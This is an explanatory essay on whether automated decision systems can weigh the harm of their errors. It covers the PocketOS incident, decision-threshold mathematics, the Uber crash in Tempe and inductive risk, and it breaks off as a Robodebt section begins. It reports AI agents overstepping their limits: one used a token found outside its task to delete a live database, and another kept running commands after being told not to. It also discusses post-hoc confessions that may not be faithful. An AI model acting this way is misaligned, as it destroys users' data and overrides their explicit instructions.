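# Whether automated systems with large responsibilities can be built to take account of the harm their errors cause

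## What it means for a system to take account of a loss

Automated decision systems are computer programs that make or propose decisions that affect people. They flag tumours on scans, issue debt notices, steer cars and, more recently, run company servers. All of them make mistakes, and some mistakes do far more harm than others. In the middle of the twentieth century, Abraham Wald built a general statistical theory around the loss that follows from a wrong decision. Engineers, philosophers and lawyers still disagree about whether that theory is enough for systems with large responsibilities, or whether a machine that can do great damage but suffers none of it is missing something.

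### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. An agent is a system that acts through tools as well as producing text, and in this report it is usually built on a language model. If a user asks how to free disk space, an agent runs the command instead of only printing it as a chatbot would.

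Most of what the public knows about the agent's conduct comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted about a day later. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and used it to send a delete command to Railway, the cloud company that hosts PocketOS's data. The command removed a storage volume, in effect a virtual disk, that held the live customer records. The whole episode took nine seconds. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, and Crane did not know that it could also delete volumes.

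The agent had a written rule, quoted in the message it produced afterwards, never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requests them. Crane adds that this is consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and with his own project's rules. Git is a program for tracking versions of code. The agent made this deletion through a call to a cloud company's interface, which is not a git command, so the rule, read literally, did not cover it, though the rule's purpose plainly did. Press coverage tended to omit the word "git". Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026), for example, described a safeguard against destructive commands in general.

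The backups seemed to be lost too, because Railway kept a volume's backups in the same volume. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were, and Crane spent the day helping rebuild bookings from payment histories and emails.

Railway later recovered more of the data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for Railway that the company recovered the database and that the customer has "all their data". He explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite, and that the old interface the agent used had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Crane confirmed the recovery in a post of 27 April, which appears in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Techzine, however, wrote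 that the data of the last few months could not be fully recovered, and Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, called the loss of those months permanent. Both match Crane's first post and neither mentions the later recovery, so Railway's version is better supported. The evidence that the recovery was complete is still only a statement from Railway, which had a reputation to repair, and a short, relieved post by Crane.

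Abdelwahab also corroborates that the agent found the token on the user's machine, that Railway's interface carried out the deletion immediately with no way to undo it, and that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. He and Crane disagree about tokens. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers, while Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make clear which kind to pick. Crane is the main source for the staging task, the credential mismatch and the rule. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* (2026) accordingly records the deletion with the word "reportedly".

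### Why the "confession" is weak evidence

Crane asked the agent why it had done it, and published the reply as a confession. The agent wrote that it had failed by guessing that the deletion would affect only staging, by not verifying this, and by not reading Railway's documentation. Anyone with the session log could check whether the agent opened the documentation, but the claim that it guessed is about what went on inside the model before the command, and the model is the only source for it. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to be skeptical of the reply for this reason.

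When a language model explains an earlier act, it runs a new computation over the conversation so far, which in this case included the deletion and an accusing question. That computation is not guaranteed to draw on whatever produced the act. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tested explanations against a cause he had planted. He gave language models multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence reporting that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three small models, with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, the sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When he asked for explanations, three of the four models he tested credited the sentence in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth in 6.4%. Eftekharizadeh notes that an explanation can omit a cause that the computation behind it used, so he concludes only that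 access to the real cause remains unproven.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on the other side. In the study, 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained their answers. Other models then predicted what each model would say about a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap to perfect prediction. (A rise in accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, would close 9 of the 30 missing points, or 30% of the gap.) So the explanations carry information about how a model tends to behave. But between 5% and 15% of them led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let four men die and cited a principle of not intervening, but it intervened when the sexes were swapped.

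A tendency across thousands of similar cases also differs from the cause of one act. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) points out that a self-report can be true without having arisen because it is true. The PocketOS agent may really have guessed, and may still have composed its confession from the transcript alone, as any reader could have done. Chatbots also apologise very readily. AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* illustrates this with a complaint to ChatGPT about advice it had never given, which was to hire a giraffe as chief executive.

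### Three questions in one

People who say that the agent did not take account of the loss may mean any of three things. They may mean that the agent does not represent the size of a loss, for example that wiping a customer database is worse than wiping a test file. They may mean that it does represent this, but that the representation does not change what it does. Or they may mean that the loss does not fall on the agent or on anyone who can change the agent.

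Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, a hospital program might print beside each scan an estimate of the years of life the patient would lose if a tumour were missed, but then sort the queue by time of arrival. The program represents the loss but does not use it in ordering the scans, and the patients who bear the loss have no say over the software.

It is harder to find a loss that changes a machine's behaviour without the machine representing it, because a loss has to be represented somewhere before it can change anything. But the people who design the machine can be the ones who represent it. Since the PocketOS deletion, Railway has held every delete order for 48 hours before making it final. The timer doesn't represent the value of anyone's bookings, and it gives a blank disk the same 48 hours. Railway's engineers weighed the possible loss when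 they built in the delay. If the timer runs out on live data, the people left without a booking cannot change Railway's code.

Another example is a shopkeeper who writes a clean-up script that deletes every file older than a year, including tax records. The script contains nothing about losses, and no loss changes what it does, but the shopkeeper bears all the harm and is the only person who can rewrite it.

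After the PocketOS deletion, the model could at least rank the loss in words. Its confession describes deleting a volume as "far worse than a force push" (a git command that overwrites shared history). No published evidence shows whether any such ranking was active when the agent sent the command. If it was, it did not stop the command. Crane cites an earlier incident in which an agent's actions also did not match its words. A Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction but ran more commands.

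The rental firms and PocketOS bore the loss. Crane could change his tokens and his rules, but not the model or Railway's interface. Railway changed the interface within days, after a very public complaint. Cursor and Anthropic, which could change the agent, lost no data, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either.

### Training loss and decision cost

Some of the confusion comes from the word "loss", which in machine learning means the number a learning algorithm reduces during training. In the first and longest phase of training, a language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, and its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The same probability gives the same loss whether the word was an adjective in a film review or the "not"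 in "do not exceed ten milligrams". Later phases use other signals, such as people's ratings of answers, which may not match any real-world loss either.

Decision cost is how bad an action is for the people affected, given a particular state of the world. For example, deleting a storage volume does almost no harm if it holds test data, but a business loses a Saturday's trade if the volume holds its live bookings.

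Textbooks call both of these a loss function, and a designer can try to make them coincide. In practice, developers choose a training loss partly for mathematical convenience, because the algorithm needs a smooth curve to descend, whereas the harm from an error often jumps. For example, squared error, a very common training loss, gives the same score to a traveller who reaches the gate five minutes before it closes and one who reaches it five minutes after, even though the second misses the flight.

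A classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, can make fewer errors than another and still do more harm. Suppose 1,000 people have a scan and 10 of them have a tumour. A false positive is acting on a condition that is absent, such as recalling a healthy person for tests. A false negative is failing to act on a condition that is present, such as sending a person with a tumour home. One classifier sends everybody home, so it makes 10 errors and is right 99% of the time. Another finds 9 of the 10 tumours but recalls 40 healthy people, so it makes 41 errors and is right 95.9% of the time. Training for accuracy favours the first classifier, because accuracy counts a false negative and a false positive as one error each. If a missed tumour is 100 times as bad as a needless recall, the first classifier's errors do 10 × 100 = 1,000 units of harm, and the second's do 1 × 100 + 40 × 1 = 140.

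Those totals can be calculated only once the outcomes are known. Before then, a system has only probabilities, so it should compare the expected loss of each action, which is the sum of the losses from its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For a patient with a 5% chance of a tumour, going home has an expected loss of 0.05 × 100 = 5, and a recall has an expected loss of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. Recall is the better choice even though the tumour is unlikely, and the ratio of the two losses determines the probability at which the better choice changes.

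The same calculation applies to the PocketOS command, here with invented figures. Suppose wiping live data loses people 10,000 minutes of work and stopping to ask loses them 5. An agent that is 99% sure the volume holds only test data faces an expected loss of 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 minutes if it deletes, so it should ask. At 99.99%, the expected loss drops to 1 minute, and deleting without asking looks better.

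The expected loss therefore depends heavily on whether 99.99% is right. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives rain an 80% chance on each of a hundred days, it rains on about 80 of them. If an agent states 99.99% but is wrong once in a hundred times, the true expected loss is 100 minutes, a hundred times the figure it used. So if the agent really was guessing, as its confession said, a bad probability could have led to the deletion even in a system that gave the loss the right weight.

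### The worry and the obvious reply

Abdelwahab was defending a product that he wants agents to use, but he still wrote that they have "no real sense of blast radius". A person knows that production and staging mean different things even when the interface treats them alike, and stops to ask for help after noticing a mistake. In Abdelwahab's experience, agents tend to keep going.

Critics can go further and argue that a larger penalty in the training formula would not make a system take account of a loss. Training reduces a number that nobody derived from the harm the system's errors would do. Language models have taken in so much writing about disasters that they can describe almost any loss fluently, which encourages people to give them responsibility. But they may not act in line with those descriptions, and when they don't, other people suffer the damage. The philosopher John Haugeland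 wrote that computers do not "give a damn", and an IBM maxim of 1979 barred them from management decisions because nobody could hold them accountable.

One reply is that a system can take account of a loss without caring about it. Decision theory has provided a method for decades, which is to assign a loss to each possible outcome, estimate the probabilities, and choose the action with the smallest expected loss. An insurer can charge more for a thatched roof without grieving for a burnt house. Railway's 48-hour delay requires no understanding of harm, and it would have reduced the PocketOS deletion to a nuisance. On this view, the failures on 24 April were a token with too much authority and a delete command with no undo.

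That reply assumes that somebody has supplied the costs, and that person may not be the one who will bear them. It also assumes that the system will act on the result, not just be able to state it. A program built around a formula does so automatically, because its output is whatever the formula returns. A language model that receives the costs as written instructions is not guaranteed to. Crane's rules were instructions of this kind, and he concluded that system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model, are "advisory, not enforcing".

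## How unequal costs set the point at which a system acts

A program designed to minimize expected loss needs no separate instruction to be careful, because the error costs it is given determine the level of confidence required before it acts. When there are only two possible actions, calculating that level takes a few lines.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a system decides whether to treat a patient for pneumonia or send the patient home. Let p be the probability that the patient has pneumonia, c_FP the decision cost of a false positive (treating someone who does not have it), and c_FN the decision cost of a false negative (sending home someone who does). For now, assume that correct decisions have a decision cost of zero.

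Treatment is a mistake only if the patient does not have pneumonia, which has probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × c_FP. Sending the patient home is a mistake only if the patient does have it, so the expected loss is p × c_FN. The system should therefore treat when

(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN

Multiplying out the left side gives c_FP − p × c_FP. Adding p × c_FP to both sides gives c_FP < p × (c_FP + c_FN), and dividing by the sum of the two costs leaves

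p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The fraction on the right is the decision threshold, the probability above which the system acts. If a missed pneumonia is 99 times as bad as an unneeded treatment, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. A patient with a 5% chance of pneumonia is well above it. The same calculation as for the tumour scan gives an expected loss of 0.95 for treating that patient and 4.95 for sending the patient home. Among a hundred such patients, treating everybody does 95 units of harm through 95 unneeded treatments, and sending everybody home does 495 units through five missed cases.

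The threshold depends only on how harmful one error is relative to the other, so doubling the harm assigned to both does not change it. The formula can therefore be used without putting a price on a life, but someone has to decide how many needless treatments are as bad as one missed case.

Wald's general method covers any number of actions and states of the world. He often assigned no probabilities to the states and instead looked for the rule with the smallest expected loss in its worst state. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) set out the two-action rule for machine learning, in which programs learn from examples. Cost-sensitive learning is the branch of machine learning that treats some errors as worse than others. Its central point, according to Elkan, is that acting as if something is true can be the best choice even when it is probably false.

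Elkan's version of the formula also includes the costs of correct decisions. The numerator is the extra cost of acting, compared with holding back, when the condition is absent. The denominator is that amount plus the extra cost of holding back when the condition is present. The invented PocketOS figures from earlier need this version because stopping to ask costs 5 minutes whatever the volume holds. If it holds test data, asking costs 5 minutes more than deleting. If it holds live data, deleting costs 9,995 minutes more than asking. The agent should therefore ask whenever the chance of live data is above 5 / (5 + 9,995), or 0.05%, and delete without asking only if it is more than 99.95% sure that the volume holds test data.

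The threshold can also differ from case to case. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank decides whether to approve a card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20 by preventing further fraud, and refusing an honest one loses it $20 by annoying the customer. Approving an honest payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $20 payment if the chance of fraud is above 34%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 3.8%.

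### When the probability is wrong

As in the PocketOS calculation, a system that weighs the harms correctly can still make the wrong choice if its probability is wrong. Suppose the model gives the pneumonia patient a probability of 0.5% when the true figure is 5%. The system calculates an expected loss of 0.995 for treatment and 0.495 for sending the patient home, so it sends the patient home. The true expected loss of sending the patient home is 4.95, about five times that of treatment.

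An error in the estimated probability doesn't change the decision if the estimate and the true value are on the same side of the threshold. With a 1% threshold, the system would treat the patient whether the model estimated 5% or 30%. So the system mainly needs to distinguish patients at 0.5% from patients at 2%, and its ability to distinguish 30% from 60% matters little.

Small probabilities are also the hardest to check. If the model is right that 1,000 patients each have a 0.5% risk of pneumonia, about 5 of them should have it, compared with about 10 if the real risk is 1%. Chance alone often moves a count of this size by two or three. A hospital would need records of many thousands of low-risk patients to be confident that its model is calibrated in the range where the decision changes.

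Elkan suggests a partial remedy for naive Bayesian classifiers. These models treat every symptom as separate evidence, so fever and sweating count as two pieces of evidence even when one causes the other, and the resulting probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 1. But the models tend to rank patients in the right order. The developer can therefore leave the probabilities alone and use past cases to find which score corresponds to a real risk of 1%. If a model's estimates are always a tenth of the true risk, the system should treat patients who score 0.1% or higher. This doesn't help if the estimates are ten times too low for elderly patients but accurate for everyone else.

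### Where to put the costs

A developer who wants a system to treat a missed pneumonia as 99 times as bad as a false alarm can apply that weight either in training or when the system makes a decision. In the first approach, the training loss counts each error on a pneumonia scan 99 times. In the second, the model learns from unweighted data and the system applies the 1% threshold to the model's output.

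Developers can weight the training examples, or change their number, to make the costs influence what the model learns. Elkan proved how large the change must be. A learning program that normally flags pneumonia at a probability of 50% will flag it at 1% if the developer keeps only one in every 99 scans without pneumonia. However, he argued that such rebalancing has little effect on what standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods learn, and he recommended training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards.

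Economists have since found cases in which putting the costs into training does harm. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested the "aligned learning premise", the idea that a model does better by the user's own standard if that standard was also its training loss. They used two image tasks. In one, a deep neural network detected diseases in chest X-rays. In the other, a transformer, the type of network that also underlies language models, identified the contents of small photographs from CIFAR, a standard test collection.

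In each run, the researchers gave one class 99 times the weight of any other. On the X-rays, they did this in turn for pneumonia and three other findings. On the photographs, they did it for the classes that were hardest for the model to classify, which were cats in the ten-class collection and maple trees in the hundred-class one. They trained one set of models with the weights in the training loss and another without weights. They then adjusted the second set's predictions by multiplying each class's probability by its weight and rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

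With two classes, the adjustment turns a 5% chance of pneumonia into 4.95 / (4.95 + 0.95), or 84%, and a 1% chance into exactly 50%. Choosing the more likely class after the adjustment is therefore the same as applying a 1% threshold before it.

They judged both sets by the weighted loss, which is the very number that the first set had been trained to reduce. They also scored the final classifications, with correct answers on the favoured class counting 99 times. The averages over five runs on images the models had not seen were:

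| Favoured class | Weighted loss, weights in training | Weighted loss, adjusted afterwards | Classification score, weights in training | Classification score, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (a cloudy patch in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
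| Cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Lower losses and higher scores are better. The models trained without weights had the lower average loss in every row. For every class except infiltration, the worst of their five runs beat the best run with weights. Their loss for pneumonia was 7% lower, and it stayed lower at every stage of training. The result was the same when the researchers weighted all the X-ray findings at once by rarity.

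The final classifications differed much less. The score for pneumonia rose by about 6%, but the scores for cardiomegaly and infiltration were the same to three decimal places, and the score for cats barely changed. The researchers had expected this, because a better probability changes a decision only if it falls on the other side of the threshold.

Autor and colleagues found that models trained without weights and left unadjusted did clearly worse, by the weighted loss, than models trained with weights. The costs therefore still have to be taken into account, but in these tests it worked better to do so after training than during it.

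### Learning and choosing

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two things that happen at once in training. The model learns how likely each class is given the image, which they call learning, and what to output given that likelihood, which they call choosing. A weight of 99 is right for choosing, but they argue that it weakens the pressure to learn.

By the adjustment formula, with a weight of 99 on pneumonia, the output that minimises the training loss is 96% for a patient whose real chance of pneumonia is 20%, and 99% for a patient whose chance is 50%. Because the best outputs are so close, learning the features of the image that tell these patients apart barely reduces the loss. If all the weight is on pneumonia, the best output is 100% for every image, and using the image does not reduce the loss at all. Making all the weights larger does not help, because developers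 would compensate by making the training steps smaller.

This explanation is less certain than the measurements. The distinctions that weighting suppresses are mostly far above the 1% threshold, where they don't affect the decision. Close to the threshold, weighting spreads the outputs apart: a true chance of 0.5% becomes 33%, and one of 2% becomes 67%. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting can strengthen the pressure to learn at extreme probabilities, and that it might work best where the early learning is very easy. Their account therefore explains worse probabilities better than worse decisions, and most of the difference they measured was in the probabilities.

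Noise is another, simpler possible explanation. Pneumonia made up only 0.3% of the training images, and counting those few images 99 times also counts their accidental features 99 times. Statisticians have long known that unneeded weights can make estimates noisier. Autor and colleagues reject this explanation because, if it were correct, unweighted models would do better even without the adjustment, and they do not. But this does not rule out noise, because even a model with good probabilities does badly on the weighted loss until the costs are applied to it.

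The evidence also covers only two applications, both image classification. Apart from the run weighted by rarity, it covers only one cost ratio. Autor and colleagues exclude sequences of decisions and data that change after training, but an agent on a company server works under both conditions. They published the study as a working paper in a series that does not use peer review. A model too simple to get every probability right will get some wrong, and weights can move those errors away from the threshold, so the paper does not rule out that weighting sometimes helps.

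Still, the finding partly supports the critics who doubt that a larger penalty in the training formula would make a system take account of a loss. In these tests, a penalty there made the system worse at avoiding the loss it represented. Using the same number at the decision step worked better, and also makes the number easier to revise. A hospital that changes its view of how bad a missed case is can change one number, while a model trained with the old ratio may need to be trained again. Being able to change the number this way makes it easier to ask who should choose it.

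### The cost ratio nobody chose

The threshold formula also works backwards. If a system acts above a threshold t, the costs that would make t the right threshold satisfy

c_FN / c_FP = (1 − t) / t

The right threshold is 20% if a miss is 4 times as bad as a false alarm, 50% if the two errors are equally bad, and 90% if a false alarm is 9 times as bad as a miss.

A developer who does not choose a decision threshold gets one of 50%. Elkan observes that standard learning algorithms are designed to maximize accuracy and so implicitly use this threshold. scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, has the same default. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a page in the library's documentation, says the default is most likely not optimal for its example task, sorting German loan applicants into good and bad risks.

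Elkan discusses the same data, which come with a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults and a cost of 1 for refusing someone who would repay. These put the threshold for refusal at 1/6, or about 17%. At the default setting, a lender would approve an applicant with a 40% chance of defaulting, for an expected loss of 2, when refusing would have an expected loss of 0.6. (Elkan objects to the figures because a refusal leaves the bank with the same cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid. That affects the bank's totals, but the threshold is 1/6 on either way of counting.)

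A developer who leaves the harm of errors out of a system does not make it neutral, because its decision threshold still sets the rate at which it trades one kind of error for another. For example, a hospital that installs a pneumonia classifier with the default threshold has a system that behaves as if a missed case were no worse than an unneeded course of treatment. Probably nobody at the hospital believes this, and it isn't written anywhere in the program, but it still affects which patients get treated.

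The implied ratio describes how a system behaves and may not reflect what anyone intended. A ward with 20 beds may admit the 20 patients at highest risk, so its threshold depends on how many people fell ill that week. The ratio also depends on the model's calibration. If only 10% of the patients given a 50% risk of pneumonia actually have it, a 50% threshold on the model's estimates is really a 10% threshold, and the implied ratio is 9 to 1 instead of 1 to 1.

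### Systems that give no probability

Many systems never produce a probability. A clinic's rule might be to treat every patient with a cough and a temperature of at least 39 degrees. An observer can still estimate the ratio of harms the rule implies by counting outcomes just below and just above the cutoff. Suppose 8% of coughing patients just below 39 degrees turn out to have pneumonia, and 12% of those just above it. The rule then works like a probability threshold between 8% and 12%, which implies that a miss is about 7 to 12 times as bad as an unneeded treatment.

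The same method gives only a limit for a system that always does the same thing. Elkan describes how C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, often reduces its tree to a single branch when one class is rare, and so puts every case in the common class. If such a system sends every patient home, and the patient most likely to have pneumonia has a 60% chance of it, the system's threshold must be at least 60%. The observer can conclude that a miss counts for at most two thirds as much as a false alarm, but can't determine the exact ratio.

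For a language-model agent, the observer would have to stage many tasks with known risks. If an agent deletes volumes without asking when 2% of such volumes hold live data, it behaves as if wiping live data were less than 49 times as bad as asking a needless question. But the same agent might stop to ask at a risk of 0.1% when given a different wording of the task. If the costs are the same in both cases and the agent had enough information to judge the risks, no single ratio fits both choices. The agent might have misjudged a risk, or it might not be weighing risks at all, and the observer can't tell which from the choices alone.

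A system that acts has an implied cost ratio only if its choices follow the probabilities fairly consistently, or if its designers fixed the point at which it acts. Other systems still make some mixture of false positives and false negatives, but no single ratio describes it.

Autor and colleagues describe a more formal version of this test for classifiers that do output probabilities. An analyst uses the outputs and the true classes to estimate which costs would explain the model's behavior, then compares them with the costs in its training loss. The method resembles inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers an actor's goals from its actions. If several sets of beliefs would lead to the same output, the analyst can't tell which one the model had.

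A rule can imply a ratio of costs without representing any loss. The clinic's temperature rule contains no more information about harm than Railway's 48-hour timer does. The people who wrote the clinic's rule may have thought hard about missed pneumonia, or they may have simply chosen a round number.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted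 by her phone. It lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment and the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk among the contributing factors.

The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was moving at 44 mph. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, changing the label several times. Each change erased the record of where she had been, so the software repeatedly lost the evidence that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

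For most of the approach, then, the failure was in the prediction and had nothing to do with costs. If a system assigns a collision zero probability, the expected loss from that collision is zero, however terrible it would be.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then held back the brakes for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this action suppression, and told investigators that the delay was meant to stop false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. The operator received no warning when the delay began.

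A needless hard stop can hurt people too. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed a needless stop. It accepts that a short delay before braking may be technically reasonable in a system still in development.

Braking at once risks a needless stop, while waiting a second risks the extra harm of a late response if the operator also fails to act. The relative weight that the delay implies for these two errors therefore depends on how often operators fail. Suppose that half of the detected emergencies were false. If operators failed once in a thousand emergencies, waiting would be the better choice as long as a late response was less than 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop. If they failed 34% of the time,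 waiting would be better only if a late response was less than about 3 times as bad. The operator in Tempe had spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards the centre console, but looking down does not always mean reacting too late, so this failure rate is only an illustration. The same second of delay can imply a high value or a very low one for a pedestrian's safety, depending on how attentive the designers expect operators to be.

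After that second, the software followed another rule. If braking within Uber's limits could still prevent the collision, the car would brake as hard as the limits allowed. If it could not, the car would sound an alert and slow down gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. In effect, the rule treated hitting a person at a lower speed as no better than hitting them at a higher one. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

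The delay itself probably changed the speed of the impact only a little, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the emergency began. Braking at Uber's maximum from the first instant would have slowed the car to about 18 mph by the time it reached her. With the limit on build-up, it would still have been moving at about 35 mph. The limit also traded one kind of error for another, because it kept false alarms from jolting the car but greatly reduced braking when the alarm was real.

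Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, it did so because the two sets of radar were likely to interfere with each other and the brake unit could not rank competing commands. Volvo's simulations suggested that the factory system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

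After the crash, Uber removed the delay, let braking force build up four times as fast, and had the car brake hard even when braking could only soften a collision. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. But it was now testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45, and had also changed much of the software, including the part that predicts where people will walk. We therefore can't tell from Uber's statement how many needless stops the delay had been preventing at the old speed.

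## Whose losses are counted, and who decides their size

The threshold formula turns a ratio of harms into a rule for acting, but someone has to supply the ratio. Philosophers of science debated who that should be long before hospitals used classifiers. They came to call the problem inductive risk, meaning the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on inconclusive evidence.

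### The argument from inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the argument its best-known form. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question. Accepting a hypothesis therefore involves a value judgement, even for a scientist who tries to keep values out of the work.

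Rudner compared the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. If wrongly passing the drug is 9,999 times as bad as wrongly scrapping it, then by the threshold formula a factory inspector should pass it only when more than 99.99% sure that it is safe. If wrongly passing the buckles is 4 times as bad as wrongly scrapping them, the threshold is 80%. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever considered the question in that form.

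In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) agreed that the standard for accepting a hypothesis depends on the consequences, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that a doctor might give to a child and a vet might give to a pet monkey. The probability that the batch contains no active virus could be high enough for the monkey but too low for the child. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe for both uses will serve one of them badly, and always using the strictest standard would be wrong for the monkey. The scientist should instead report the probability and let the doctor and the vet each decide what to do.

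Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% accepts the hypothesis that it is 99%, and so still has to make a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis any more than they should accept others. But he counted the objection among the strongest against his own view, and admitted that the difficulties might be fatal.

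Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, found value judgements earlier, in the making of the data. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. Regulators relied heavily on the results. Pathologists examined the slides of the female rats' livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. The paper industry requested the 1990 review, in which seven pathologists settled their disagreements about slides by majority vote.

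Calling every borderline growth harmless makes dioxin look safer, which can lead to weak regulation and harm to the public, while calling them all cancerous makes it look more dangerous and can burden industry needlessly. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have removed the problem, because visible liver damage would still have shown them which rats had received the two higher doses. After the 1990 review, Maine relaxed its regulation of dioxin.

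A defender of Jeffrey could ask the pathologists to record a probability for each slide instead of a verdict. That would help with the slides, but nobody can attach a probability to every choice in a study, from the strain of rat to the samples thrown out as unreliable. Any probability a scientist reports will therefore depend on some of the judgements Douglas describes.

### When nobody is waiting for the probability

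Jeffrey's division of labour needs a person, such as a doctor or a vet, to make the decision. A program that prints a probability beside a scan fits it well, because a radiologist reads the number and decides. It doesn't fit an agent that is about to delete a storage volume, because the agent itself either sends the command or holds back. If it stops to ask a person, it has already treated the risk as high enough to justify interrupting them. A system that acts by itself must have some standard for how much evidence is enough, and whoever set that standard, or left it at a default, made the value judgement.

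An automated system can still follow part of Jeffrey's proposal. A model can estimate the probability, and a separate step can weigh the losses. This arrangement worked better in the tests by Autor and colleagues. The doctor and the vet could then use the same vaccine model with different thresholds. Somebody still has to choose the thresholds, but other people can find them and argue about them.

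Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, applies the argument to programs that sort cases into two classes, such as one a bank uses to sort loan applicants into low and high risks. The modeller fills in a cost matrix, a table of how bad each combination of predicted and true class would be. Refusing a good customer is the worse error if the bank cares more about taking opportunities than about security, and lending to a bad customer is worse if it cares more about security. The same records of past customers will produce different models depending on how the modeller fills in the matrix, and Karaca argues that the records cannot determine how to fill it in. But he agrees with Jeffrey that comparing a finished model's predictions with the true answers requires no social values.

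Karaca's argument starts from the fact that many different models fit the same data. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, considers some arguments of this kind too quick, though he supports their conclusion. The case for a value judgement in setting the threshold doesn't depend on that dispute, because even a bank that knew every applicant's exact chance of default would have to weigh a bad loan against a good customer turned away.

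A bigger difficulty is whose values the modeller should use. Karaca says the users' values, in particular how much risk they can bear. In his example the user is the bank. An applicant the bank wrongly refuses may lose a house or a business, but the bank's matrix needs to include only the profit it missed. The people who buy a system can have very different losses from the people it makes decisions about, and the modeller usually works for the buyers.

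### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian government scheme that used automated calculations to demand money back from people who had received welfare payments. It began in 2015 as a budget measure and looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. The main source is the *Report* (2023) of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland.

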